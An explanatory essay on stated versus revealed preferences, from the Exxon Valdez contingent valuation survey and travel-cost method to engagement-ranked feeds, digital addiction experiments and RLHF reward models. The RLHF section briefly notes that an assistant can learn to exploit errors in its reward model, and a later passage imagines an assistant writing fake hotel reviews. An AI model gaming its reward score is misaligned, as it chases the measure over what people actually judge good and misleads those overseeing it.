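# Engagement metrics or stated judgments as the target for recommender and assistant training

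## Stated and revealed preferences in economics and in AI training

Companies train recommender systems and AI assistants to do well on some measure of what people want. A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the posts, videos or products on a person's screen, and an AI assistant is a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. The measure can be based on what people do, such as which posts they click, how long they watch and whether they come back the next day. It can also be based on what people say when asked, such as whether a video was worth their time or which of two answers they prefer. These two kinds of evidence often conflict, so a company's choice between them may change the product it ends up with.

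Economists have for decades distinguished revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which they infer from people's answers to questions. In *Lost Recreational Value from the Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2016) used both to estimate the monetary value of the seaside trips that visitors to Northwest Florida lost because of the 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Trips people had taken counted as revealed preference, since they had spent money and hours of driving on them. Trips people said they had cancelled because of the oil counted as stated preference. People reported both kinds of trips in the same online questionnaire, so the distinction is a little blurry even in this standard example.

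Economists generally trust behaviour more than stated preferences. Banzhaf (2016), in *Constructing markets*, a history of the survey method discussed here, recounts two reasons. Milton Friedman held that people's own understanding of their actions need not match a scientific description of them. Paul Samuelson expected selfish people to misreport how much they value a public good (something everyone enjoys whether or not they pay, such as clean air) to sway the outcome.

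Public goods aren't sold in markets, so economists can't infer their value from what people buy. In the early 1960s Robert Davis, a doctoral student at Harvard, got around this by interviewing visitors to the Maine woods. He asked whether they would still have come if the trip had cost a certain amount more, and raised the amount until they said no. Economists now call this survey method contingent valuation, because the answers are contingent on the scenario described. Interviewers ask people what they would pay for a public good, or how they would vote on it at a given cost. Davis and a colleague, Jack Knetsch, compared the answers with estimates based on how far visitors had travelled, and the two methods gave similar results. Nobody can run that comparison for passive-use value (also called non-use value or existence value), which is the value people place on something they never use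 or visit. An oil spill in a remote part of Alaska led to a dispute over this limitation, with billions of dollars at stake.

### Forty minutes about an oil spill

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The State of Alaska, preparing to sue, paid for a contingent valuation survey of American households. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe the at-home interviews with the survey's 1,043 respondents in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*.

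The interview took about 40 minutes, almost half of it spent on explanation. At first the respondent did not know that the subject was the spill. The interviewer then showed maps and colour photographs of the port, the glacier and live wildlife. The designers left out pictures of oiled birds to avoid pushing the answers up. The respondent heard that searchers had found 22,600 dead birds, that scientists put the real toll between 75,000 and 150,000, that no bird species faced extinction, and that the populations would recover within three to five years.

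The interviewer then described the plan. For ten years, until every tanker had to have a double hull, two large Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound to prevent an accident or, if one happened, to contain the oil. Oil companies and households would each pay a one-time tax towards the plan. Before asking for a vote, the interviewer read out respectable reasons to say no: the plan protects only this one area, the household may have more important uses for the money, or it may not be able to afford the tax. The interviewer then asked whether the respondent would vote for the plan if it cost the household a stated sum.

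The researchers varied that sum at random. The share voting yes was 67% at $10, 52% at $30, 51% at $60 and 34% at $120. Each respondent then voted again at a second price, higher after a yes and lower after a no. The interviewer also asked for reasons and gave lukewarm supporters a chance to change their vote. Finally, the interviewer asked who respondents thought had paid for the survey. The most common guess, at 42%, was Exxon or the oil companies.

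Two votes place a person's willingness to pay (WTP), the most they would give up to get something, within an interval. Someone who votes yes at $30 and no at $60 has a WTP between those amounts. Carson and colleagues fitted a curve to these intervals and got a median of about $30 per household. They multiplied it by the number of English-speaking households, roughly 90 million, to get $2.8 billion, which is usually rounded to $3 billion.

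They call that a lower bound, with some justification. A minority with high values pulls the mean well above the median. Even if every respondent is placed at the bottom of his or her interval, the mean is $53.60 and the total is $4.87 billion. The choice of question may also have lowered the estimate. Because the public had already suffered the loss, the right measure in theory was willingness to accept (WTA), the least a person would take to give something up or put up with its loss. WTA is at least as large as WTP, but the designers avoided it because respondents find the idea of selling a public good implausible.

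### Who paid for the quarrel

The other number came from behaviour. Jerry Hausman, Gregory Leonard and Daniel McFadden used data on fishing, boating, hunting and hiking trips before and after the spill to estimate the recreational loss for 1989 at $3.8 million. The survey figure is more than 700 times as large, but it measures what households across the United States, most of them with no plan to visit the area, would pay to prevent another such spill, while the $3.8 million covers only the trips people lost.

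A federal appeals court had ruled in 1989 that passive-use losses count as damages, so a great deal of money depended on whether anyone could measure them. Randall (1993), in *Passive-use values and contingent valuation*, a defence of the method, pointed out that the measurement could even affect whether polluters had to pay for clean-up. The law excused them from restoration whose cost was "grossly disproportionate" to the value restored, and a $3 billion clean-up would surely qualify if weighed only against $3.8 million of lost recreation.

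Alaska's study was a legal document from the start. The title page of the original report, *A Contingent Valuation Study of Lost Passive Use Values* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 1992), names the state's Attorney General as its recipient. A defendant would normally hire economists to produce a lower figure, but *Fraught with Controversy* (Maas and Svorenčík, 2017) recounts that Exxon organised an attack on contingent valuation itself, the method most likely to produce any such figure. According to Randall, Exxon and the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, commissioned a consulting firm called Cambridge Economics to study the method's reliability, and the firm's researchers presented a group of these studies at a public meeting in Washington in April 1992. Hausman edited the resulting volume, to which McFadden contributed, and its overall conclusion was that contingent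 valuation is unreliable. Banzhaf, who discloses that he worked alongside some of the Exxon-side researchers in those years, writes that the meeting became notorious for bad feeling.

So one party with an interest in the case paid for the most famous survey, and another paid for the most famous attacks on surveys. This explains why the debate was so heated, but it is no reason to dismiss either side's work, since both published designs that others could criticise.

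It is unclear whether the survey affected how much Exxon paid. Exxon settled in 1991 for about $1 billion in damages, in addition to the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. Carson (2012) writes in *Contingent Valuation* that Exxon settled after seeing the results. Randall, writing much closer to the events, says the parties agreed on terms before the valuation studies were complete.

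### The panel's verdict

Meanwhile, Congress had passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing damage from future spills. Faced with two opposing camps, the agency appointed a panel chaired by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. The other members were three economists and Howard Schuman, a survey researcher.

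Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several of the criticisms of contingent valuation compelling. They expected people to overstate what they would pay when nothing was at stake, and they placed the burden of proof on the survey designer. But they rejected the claim that the results hold no useful information. They concluded that studies that followed strict guidelines could produce estimates reliable enough to serve as "the starting point of a judicial process" for setting damages, meaning a benchmark for judges and juries to weigh along with other evidence. They compared such studies to market research on new products, which is useful but tends to give estimates that are too high.

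Carson calls the report cautiously supportive, and Banzhaf reads it as faint praise. Both readings seem right. The panel also endorsed long personal interviews after careful pretesting, the cost of which would probably limit the method to major spills. The report did not settle the debate. In *Contingent Valuation*, a 2012 critique, Hausman still argued that respondents often invent their answers on the spot.

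### How a feed turns actions into a score

Social platforms have abundant data on user behaviour. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day of discussion among academics and staff from seven large platforms, and it provides useful terms. Engagement is an action by a user on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent watching. Retention is whether users keep coming back, which platforms usually measure as daily or monthly active users. An item-level survey is a question about one piece of content, such as "is this item worth your time?"

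Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. For each post that a user might see, models estimate the probability of each action. The ranking system multiplies every estimate by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a click × chance of a click) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

In an invented example with two posts, a click has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10. The platform has also asked a small sample of users whether posts were worth their time, and has trained a model to predict any user's answer. The last column includes that prediction in the sum, with weight 2. Real systems often have hundreds more terms.

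| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Chance of "worth my time" | Score from clicks and comments | Score with the survey added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political quarrel | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
| Bicycle repair guide | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 1.45 |

The quarrel ranks well above the repair guide on engagement alone, and almost all of its lead comes from comments. Adding the survey term puts the repair guide first once the survey weight exceeds 1.5. Whoever sets the weights at the company is therefore deciding, perhaps without thinking of it this way, how many clicks a "yes" on the survey is worth.

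This is only one of the places where a platform can be said to maximise something, and arguments about "maximising engagement" often slide between them. Cunningham and colleagues separate four:

- The company goal is a headline number such as daily active users or revenue.
- Over six to twelve months a team may compare its users with a holdout group that never received the new features.
- A launch test runs for a week or two, and its results help decide whether a change ships.
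- The ranking weight is the number in the formula above.

Short-term and long-term measures of engagement can move in opposite directions. In 2012 YouTube switched from maximising clicks to maximising a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell in the short term, but retention rose in the long term. The change would have looked like a failure in a short test that measured only clicks. A system can also use stated preferences to serve a goal based on revealed ones, as when a company gives survey answers a large ranking weight because doing so keeps people coming back.

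### How an assistant learns from judgments

Assistant training, by contrast, started from stated judgments. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited for much of the first ChatGPT's success, was developed because it is hard to write down what makes an answer good. People find it much easier to recognise the better of two answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the basic recipe in three steps.

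First, developers take a model that can only continue text and train it on examples of questions with good answers, so that it responds as an assistant would.

Second, they collect human comparisons of answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. The usual formula, which statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model, ties the scores to the choices:

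chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that scores one point higher than another has about a 73% chance of being chosen over it. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so a reward score has no natural zero and no unit. The scores can rank answers, but unlike the Alaska survey's $30, they don't measure value in money.

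Third, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the assistant towards whatever scored well. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because the score only approximates human judgment and an assistant can learn to exploit errors in it. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train on tasks with checkable answers, and AI models supply some of the comparisons, although Lambert reports that leading labs still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

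The human comparisons come mostly from paid workers, who follow written instructions and often mark how strongly they prefer one answer. The likeness to contingent valuation is weaker here because a respondent in the Alaska survey voted on a tax for their own household, while a paid worker may be judging an answer that someone else needs. Lambert leaves open whether these workers apply the instructions or their own values.

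Users supply judgments too. ChatGPT has shown people two answers and asked them to choose, and many assistants put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. Companies use these judgments to train models or only to evaluate them, depending on the product. Image generators can collect data that falls between stated and revealed preferences. Midjourney shows several pictures for each request and uses the user's selection as training data.

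Finally, any company that runs an assistant can observe users' behaviour, such as who returns, who closes the tab and who asks the same question again. A company can have these records without training on them. Lambert mentions such signals and warns that developers may adopt them without asking how the measurement will interact with later training.

The table below orders the signals from behaviour to statement. The order is an inference from how each signal works, not a published scale, and the middle rows are debatable because a "like", for example, is both an act and a message.

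| Signal | Where it arises | What the person does | Place on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits, continued use | Feeds and assistants | Comes back or stays away | Behaviour |
| Clicks, watch time | Feeds | Spends attention on an item | Behaviour |
| Picking one of several images | Image generators | Takes the picture he or she wants | Behaviour, in the form of a comparison |
| Likes, comments | Feeds | Reacts, often in view of others | Between the two |
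| Thumbs up or down | Assistants | Volunteers an opinion | Mostly statement |
| Choice between two answers in the app | Assistants | Judges replies to his or her own question | Statement |
| Item-level survey | Feeds | Answers a question about one item | Statement |
| Paid comparison | Assistants | Judges replies under written instructions | Statement, often on behalf of others |

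## What engagement shows about what users want

Someone who drives two hours to a lake has given up fuel, money and half a day, so it seems safe to conclude that the visit was worth at least that much to them. Economists reason in the same way about groceries and houses, and so does a company that treats watch time as a sign that users like what they watch. The step from the act to the preference rests on four premises:

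- The person knew what else they could have had.
- They understood what they were choosing.
- They chose deliberately, not from reflex or because doing otherwise took effort.
- They bore the cost, so that choosing one thing meant giving up another.

When the inference from an act to a preference rests on a false premise, the act is still evidence of something, but perhaps not of a preference. For example, a family that swims in a lake without knowing it contains sewage has not shown that it accepts the sewage.

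### Pricing a lake from the drive

Some public goods affect what people spend in markets. As Carson points out, they may raise the price of nearby houses, or people may have to buy something else to enjoy them. Visitors to a lake with free entry, for example, have to pay for the trip. The travel cost method treats the cost of getting there as the price of admission and compares people who live at different distances. Davis and Knetsch used this kind of estimate to check the survey answers from the Maine woods.

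Suppose that four towns of 10,000 people each lie at different distances from a lake. All the numbers are invented.

| Town | Cost of a return trip | Visits per year | Entrance fee that would end all visits | Value to visitors beyond what they spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | 3,000 | $30 | $45,000 |
| B | $20 | 2,000 | $20 | $20,000 |
| C | $30 | 1,000 | $10 | $5,000 |
| D | $40 | 0 | none needed | $0 |

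Every extra $10 in travel costs goes with 1,000 fewer visits. The economist assumes that people in town A would respond to a $10 entrance fee as people in town B respond to an extra $10 in travel costs, so A's visits would fall from 3,000 to 2,000, and a $30 fee would end them. The keenest visitor from A would therefore have paid almost $30 more than the trip cost, and the least keen almost nothing more, for an average of $15. Multiplying by 3,000 visits gives $45,000, and adding the results of the same calculation for the other towns brings the lake's yearly value to $70,000.

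The method can go wrong when a premise or an assumption about the towns fails. Much of what goes into a trip is time, and the economist has to choose a dollar value for it. If the costs in the table were all time, doubling the assumed value of an hour would double the lake's value to $140,000, with no change in visits. Some visitors are on their way to see relatives and would have paid for most of the drive anyway. Others moved to town A because they love the lake, so people in town B are a poor guide to what they would do. The method also leaves out people who care about the lake but never go there.

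Still, the premises hold fairly well for visits to a lake. Most visitors have been before and know roughly what else they could do on a Saturday, and few people drive two hours on impulse.

### The same premises on a feed

The comparison with feeds that follows is an inference, not a published finding, although several studies bear on parts of it.

Users of a feed choose only among the posts the ranking system shows them, so the company gets no data on how they would have responded to the rest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related problem: when a system ranks posts on both predicted engagement and quality, the posts users see are a poor guide to how the two are related.

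Users also often have to open an item to find out what it is. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, surveyed thousands of people in China about shopping sites and short-video apps, and 94% said they had hesitated over a recommended item. They also report that 54% of users who clicked through to an item's details went no further. Such a click is closer to inspecting a product than to buying it.

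Engagement can reflect a default rather than a deliberate choice, as when a video on autoplay starts unless the user stops it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document, quoted in a 2023 court case, that shows how much defaults can matter. When a setting that hides the number of likes was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. An analyst looking only at behaviour would conclude in the first case that almost nobody wants the setting, and in the second that about a third of users are happy with it.

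Users give up time to use a feed, but only a few seconds at once, so a person can spend two hours on it without ever having decided to. The feed also has no equivalent of towns A and B, because it is free for everyone and the company rarely knows what each user's time is worth. The company can see how much people use the feed but not how use would change with the price, which is the information the economist used to value the lake.

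### A user with two selves

Of the four premises, deliberate choice has received the most careful treatment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) begin *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

One model divides a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which cares how the whole session turns out. The impulsive self reacts first, and if the item hooks it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue.

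After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more, and a probability *p* that the impulsive self carries the session on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. On average, a session contains:

wanted items = 1 / (1 − q)

unwanted items = p / (1 − p)

The expression for wanted items is the average number of steps until an event that has a chance of 1 − *q* at each step. If the reflective self has a one in ten chance of being satisfied after each item, so that *q* is 0.9, it wants ten items on average. The unwanted items begin only after it is satisfied. There may be none, because the user leaves at once if the last wanted item fails to hook the impulsive self. The average number of unwanted items is 0.5/0.5, or 1, when *p* is 0.5, and 0.95/0.05, or 19, when *p* is 0.95.

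Suppose a wanted item is worth 3 to the user, an unwanted item is worth 0, and the time either one takes would be worth 1 if spent elsewhere. The user then gains 2 from each wanted item and loses 1 on each unwanted item.

| Moreishness (p) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
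| 0.95 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 10 | 24 | 0 (34 if the user came) | 0 (−4 if the user came) |

A company that tracks session length sees steady progress down to the last row. The longest session a user will put up with has 30 items, at a *p* of about 0.952, and gives the user exactly zero benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever moreishness is the only thing that changes, the content that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self foresees that it won't be able to stop, and it can only decide whether to open the app. So the user quits "cold turkey", apparently without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

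Session length alone can't show which row a user is in, because a session of 29 items could also come from someone with a *p* of zero who wanted all 29 and gained 58 from them. The company in the model tries to make users as well off as possible, but it fails because it takes their behaviour at face value.

Engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want even when they aren't acting on impulse. A long series of instructional videos holds people for longer than one short video that answers their question, but serves them worse. However, Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on the platform is very moreish (likely to leave people wanting more) and all of it is worth about the same. Moreishness isn't always bad either, since people may also enjoy what hooks them. In that case, engagement and welfare rise together at first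 and then diverge.

This model is theoretical, and it treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. Some people would object that an evening of aimless scrolling is as much their own choice as the plan it replaced. But the concern about engagement doesn't depend on this model alone. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, 2024) also finds theoretically that optimising engagement signals can leave users much worse off. It suggests that platforms, which can recommend several items at once, show a risky item that a user might love next to popular ones, losing little engagement in the short run.

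### What users lose without ranking

The best evidence in favour of engagement comes from tests that removed engagement-based ranking. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that they had kept some users for months or years on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on the platform and came back less often. Some results are public. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter had kept a group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

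The drop in time spent after ranking was removed is weak evidence that users want ranking, because removing content that is merely hard to stop watching or reading would also shorten sessions. The drop in return visits is stronger evidence. If ranking mainly kept people there against their wishes, we would expect at least some of them to be more eager to come back once it was gone.

However, these experiments didn't isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the ranked feeds also used many other signals, including measures of quality, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters. In the 2020 experiment, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram when users switched to chronological order. So part of what users missed may have been the quality measures. The experiments also measured only the people reading the feed, not the people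 posting to it.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told an Australian press briefing in September 2026 that without ranking, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and the satisfaction scores users give also drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). He said this happens because posts from companies, brands and publishers overwhelm a chronological feed. Australia was then consulting on a bill that would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. Constantin replies that the bill's supporters want lower engagement, and that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

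That is a good answer to the engagement figure but not to the satisfaction scores. If users also say they like the chronological feed less, their stated and revealed preferences agree, and the case for ranking becomes much stronger. But Mosseri has an obvious interest in the outcome, and a sharp drop is hard to weigh without a number or the wording of the question. Even if his claim is taken at face value, it supports ranking over no ranking but doesn't show that users like the feed with the most engagement best.

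YouTube's retention rose after it began to count watch time, which supports a narrower claim in favour of engagement, that some kinds of behaviour are better evidence of what users want than others. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that long comments seemed to matter more for retention than short ones, and that bookmarking a post or following its author also mattered a lot. The premises about effort and deliberate choice would lead one to expect this, since these acts take more effort or thought than a click.

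### Paying for a limit

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, ran an experiment in 2020 that measured how much use people themselves regard as too much. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

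For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Feeds are normally free, but an hour of scrolling now cost these users $2.50 in lost payments. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It stayed 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests a habit effect where using less now makes people want less later.

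Separately, they gave some participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. In most cases, users couldn't immediately override a limit. Setting limits was optional, but 78% of those with the tool set limits that constrained their use and kept them into the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the tool. When they compared the bonus with a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because it would give them a reason to cut down.

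These results are a problem for anyone who trusts what people do over what they say, because the results also come from what people do. A shopper with settled preferences would never pay to have fewer options or welcome a higher price. People who do these things expect that they will later make choices they don't want to make.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to the results to estimate how much use came from poor self-control. The limits alone suggest 22 minutes a day, but every extra minute also strengthens the habit that produces more use later. Including that effect raises the estimate to 48 minutes, or 31% of use. The amount varies widely between people, so a company that discounted everybody's watch time by a third would be wrong about most of its users. In *Digital addiction*, a later account of the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the figure below 10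 minutes a day for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as a straight-line relation between price and use. The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys helped people set limits that matched their own idea of the right amount of use, which probably made the limits more effective. Short-video feeds have also grown a lot since then. These caveats don't cast doubt on the basic finding, but the exact share could well be different today.

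Someone can overuse an app and still be much better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. The experiment raised the paid group's overall well-being score by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because people could concentrate better.

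Allcott and colleagues would most like to know which features are addictive and which are merely engaging. People who have tried a merely engaging feature want to allow themselves more of it in future, whereas they use an addictive one in the moment but would rather not have had it. Both kinds increase time spent. The distinction now matters in court. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages.

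### Watching without wanting

Much of what people regret is less dramatic than addiction. Zou and colleagues call it "tolerance" when someone opens an item out of curiosity, realises it isn't what they wanted and carries on for a while anyway. In their surveys, 59% of respondents said they felt frustrated after spending a long time on something that turned out not to interest them, and 70% said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The respondents came through a website for software developers, and people can easily say they would leave without doing so, so the 70% in particular deserves little weight.

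Records of users' actual behaviour are better evidence. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, people who often clicked on products and did nothing further were more likely to use the site less the following week. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern on the video app Kuaishou among people who watched smaller shares of the videos they opened. These are only correlations, and someone losing interest in the site or app for another reason would behave the same way.

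The researchers then ran an experiment on a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users. Its ranking model had treated every click as a success. They changed the training data so that a click counted fully only if the user then watched a larger share of the video than they usually did. In one test they counted the remaining clicks as failures, and in another as weak successes. Over seven days, the share of users who came back the next day rose by 0.67% in one test and 0.36% in the other, while time spent per visit fell.

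The label is crude, since even a delighted user watches some videos for less time than their own average, and a week is short. But the result undermines the case for training on clicks, because the old system had been treating some of its mistakes as successes. It does less to undermine the case for behavioural data in general, because the improvement came from analysing behaviour more closely, without asking users anything.

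### Whether coming back is better evidence

That experiment measured success by retention, the natural alternative for someone who accepts the criticisms of clicks and time spent. The argument is that a person may keep watching on impulse, but opening the app again the next day is a new decision.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model supports this up to a point. In the model, only the reflective self decides whether to start a session, so the number of people who come is a better guide to what users want than how long they stay. Suppose three users, as before, want ten items worth 3 each, but their time is worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per item. When *p* is 0.5, all three come and watch 11 items each, 33 in total. When *p* rises to 0.95, the user with the most valuable time stays away and the other two watch 29 each. Total viewing rises to 58, so only the drop in the number of users shows that something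 is wrong.

But in the same example, the user whose time is worth 1 still comes, even though the benefit has fallen from 19 to 1. A return visit shows that someone expects to gain something, but not how much. Similarly, a single trip to the lake shows only that it was worth the drive. So retention can stay level for a long time while users get less and less from the product.

Retention picks up effects that short tests of engagement miss, including cases where the long-term effect is the opposite of the short-term one. Facebook removed some quality terms, such as its clickbait penalty, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users, according to the documents that Cunningham and colleagues collect. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5%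 after three weeks but had recovered and risen further after three months.

The more serious doubt is whether users return deliberately. Zou and colleagues point to earlier research in which people returned out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. Some also stay because their friends do. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, over 70% of participants said that they often or always checked their phones immediately after waking up, which seems more like habit than a considered choice. Habits also carried over from one week to the next, so each visit is partly a result of earlier use. And participants underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after being reminded of their recent use. Users who misjudge themselves in this way would take somewhat longer to quit than the model's clear-sighted user.

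Retention is also hard to train on. According to *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), return visits are rare, they come late, and any single recommendation contributes only a little to them. Engineers therefore look for earlier signals that predict return visits, which brings them back to engagement. In that study of light users of a platform, the relationship between several shallow signals and later sustained use changed sign once the researchers controlled for how many items people had seen. Saving an item and engaging deeply with varied content still predicted sustained use.

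Retention is thus the better of the common behavioural measures, but what people choose for themselves in advance may be better evidence. Some participants in the time-limit experiment could extend a limit only after waiting two, five or twenty minutes. The delay was meant to reduce temptation by having people decide about the near future rather than the next second. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using break reminders in a similar way, because if many people leave as soon as a break interrupts the feed, the content was probably keeping them there against their wishes.

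People rarely make such choices unprompted. On most platforms, only a few percent of users use any ranking control beyond following accounts, while 89% of the participants who had the limit tool used it after a survey guided them through it. A company that wants users to make these choices has to prompt them, and asking how much time someone would like to spend is close to asking a survey question.

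## Values that leave no trace in behaviour

The lake in the earlier example was valued at $70,000 a year, counting only the people who drive there. Suppose a million others in the same state never go but would each give 20 cents a year to keep it as it is, which adds $200,000. If a mining company could earn $100,000 a year by draining the lake, an economist who had only travel records would recommend the mine, even though the lake would be worth $270,000 a year with everyone counted.

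In his 1967 article "Conservation Reconsidered", John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, brought into economics people who value nature without using it. Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017) recounts that he gave several reasons people value the natural environment: they use it, they enjoy the existence of a unique landscape, or they want to keep the option of enjoying it later. Someone who would hate to spend a night in the wilderness can still be glad it's there and willing to give something up to keep it. To Krutilla, wanting to preserve a wild river was as much an economic preference as wanting electricity from a dam on it, since choosing either means giving up the other.

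House prices and travel costs can't reveal this preference, because someone who only wants a place to exist buys nothing. Nobody can charge them for it either, since people can be glad that a forest exists whether or not they pay. A single-issue popular vote would reveal the value, but Carson notes that Americans never get such votes nationally and seldom get them locally.

Carson points out that leaving the value out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to setting it at zero, just as banning an activity outright amounts to setting the value of what the ban protects at infinity. Before the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Alaska's oil shippers had dropped escort tugs, which seemed expensive and unnecessary. The Coast Guard introduced a version of the survey's escort plan after the spill, and by 2012 tugs had intervened four times to control a tanker. Nobody can know whether a valuation would have saved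 the original tugs, but much of their benefit had no price to weigh against their cost.

### Warm glow, altruism and the missing check

Critics doubt that people's answers about distant places measure the value of those places. Some suspect that respondents are seeking a "warm glow", the economist James Andreoni's term for the pleasure people take in giving, whatever the gift achieves. If so, a yes to protecting seabirds reflects how good it feels to support a good cause, and supporting another one might have felt just as good.

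Defenders can reply that people who vote for a real conservation tax feel the glow too, and that a pleasant feeling is a benefit like any other. This answers only part of the objection. If the pleasure comes from saying yes, respondents have had it by the end of the interview, whether or not anyone carries out the plan, so it can't be a benefit of the plan. A better reply is that support in the Alaska survey halved as the price rose from $10 to $120, so many respondents were weighing the cost and not merely expressing approval. That drop doesn't show whether they also weighed how much the plan would protect.

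Another objection is that although people do care, counting their concern can count the same benefit twice. This objection gave a 1997 economics article its title, *Does Altruism Undermine Existence Value?* In an invented example, a park would cost $80 a year. Ann would visit it and values it at $60. Ben would never go, but he is fond of Ann and values every dollar she gains at 50 cents, so he would pay $30 for her to have it. Together they seem to value the park at $90, more than it costs.

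But if Ben cares about Ann's gains, he also cares about what she pays. If Ann pays her full $60, she gains nothing, and Ben has no reason to pay the other $20. Lowering Ann's share by a dollar makes Ben willing to pay 50 cents more, but it raises his share by a dollar. So no split leaves both of them better off, and the park is worth only Ann's $60.

The calculation changes if Ben cares about the park's birds, or wants Ann to get fresh air. He would then pay his $30 regardless of her tax bill, and the $90 is correct. (Economists call wanting someone else to have a particular thing paternalistic altruism.) So the objection applies only to concern for other people's overall welfare. A household in Ohio that would pay to protect Alaskan seabirds may not be thinking about other people at all.

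The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can check the survey results. *Misleading Quantification* (1994), published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, points out that, by definition, there is no activity from which to estimate non-use values. In *Contingent Valuation: Is Some Number Better than No Number?*, Diamond and Hausman (1994) conclude that surveys must therefore pass tests of internal consistency, and that none they knew of had passed. The ordinary check is indeed missing, but that makes the size of the value uncertain. It doesn't support a value of zero, because nobody can check zero against purchases either.

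### What clicks can't register

The parallel with feeds and assistants is again an inference. It covers three situations with different remedies: a user may care what a system does to other people, the system may harm people who don't use it, and people may use it only because others do.

Concern for others is the closest match to Krutilla's wilderness. A man might click on every political quarrel in his feed but prefer that the platform not show them to his teenage nephew. A hotel owner might be delighted with the fake reviews an assistant wrote for her and give it a thumbs-up, but be appalled to learn that it writes them for every hotel. The companies collect his clicks and her thumbs-up, but not their views on what the products should do for other people, because neither product gives users a way to record those views.

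The economists' objections apply here too. The uncle gives up nothing by saying that teenagers should see better videos, and saying it probably feels good. If the nephew enjoys his feed and the company already counts that enjoyment, adding the uncle's pleasure in it counts it twice. That leaves the uncle's wish that his nephew would watch something other than what the nephew likes. Ben counts this wish in full, yet many people would object to a platform that gave users a say in each other's viewing. The fake reviews are an easier case because the travellers who read them would object as well.

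People who don't use a product are missing from the company's behavioural data. A student without Instagram, for example, may miss a party because her friends announced it there. This is a harm rather than a passive-use value, but neither shows up in data on what users do.

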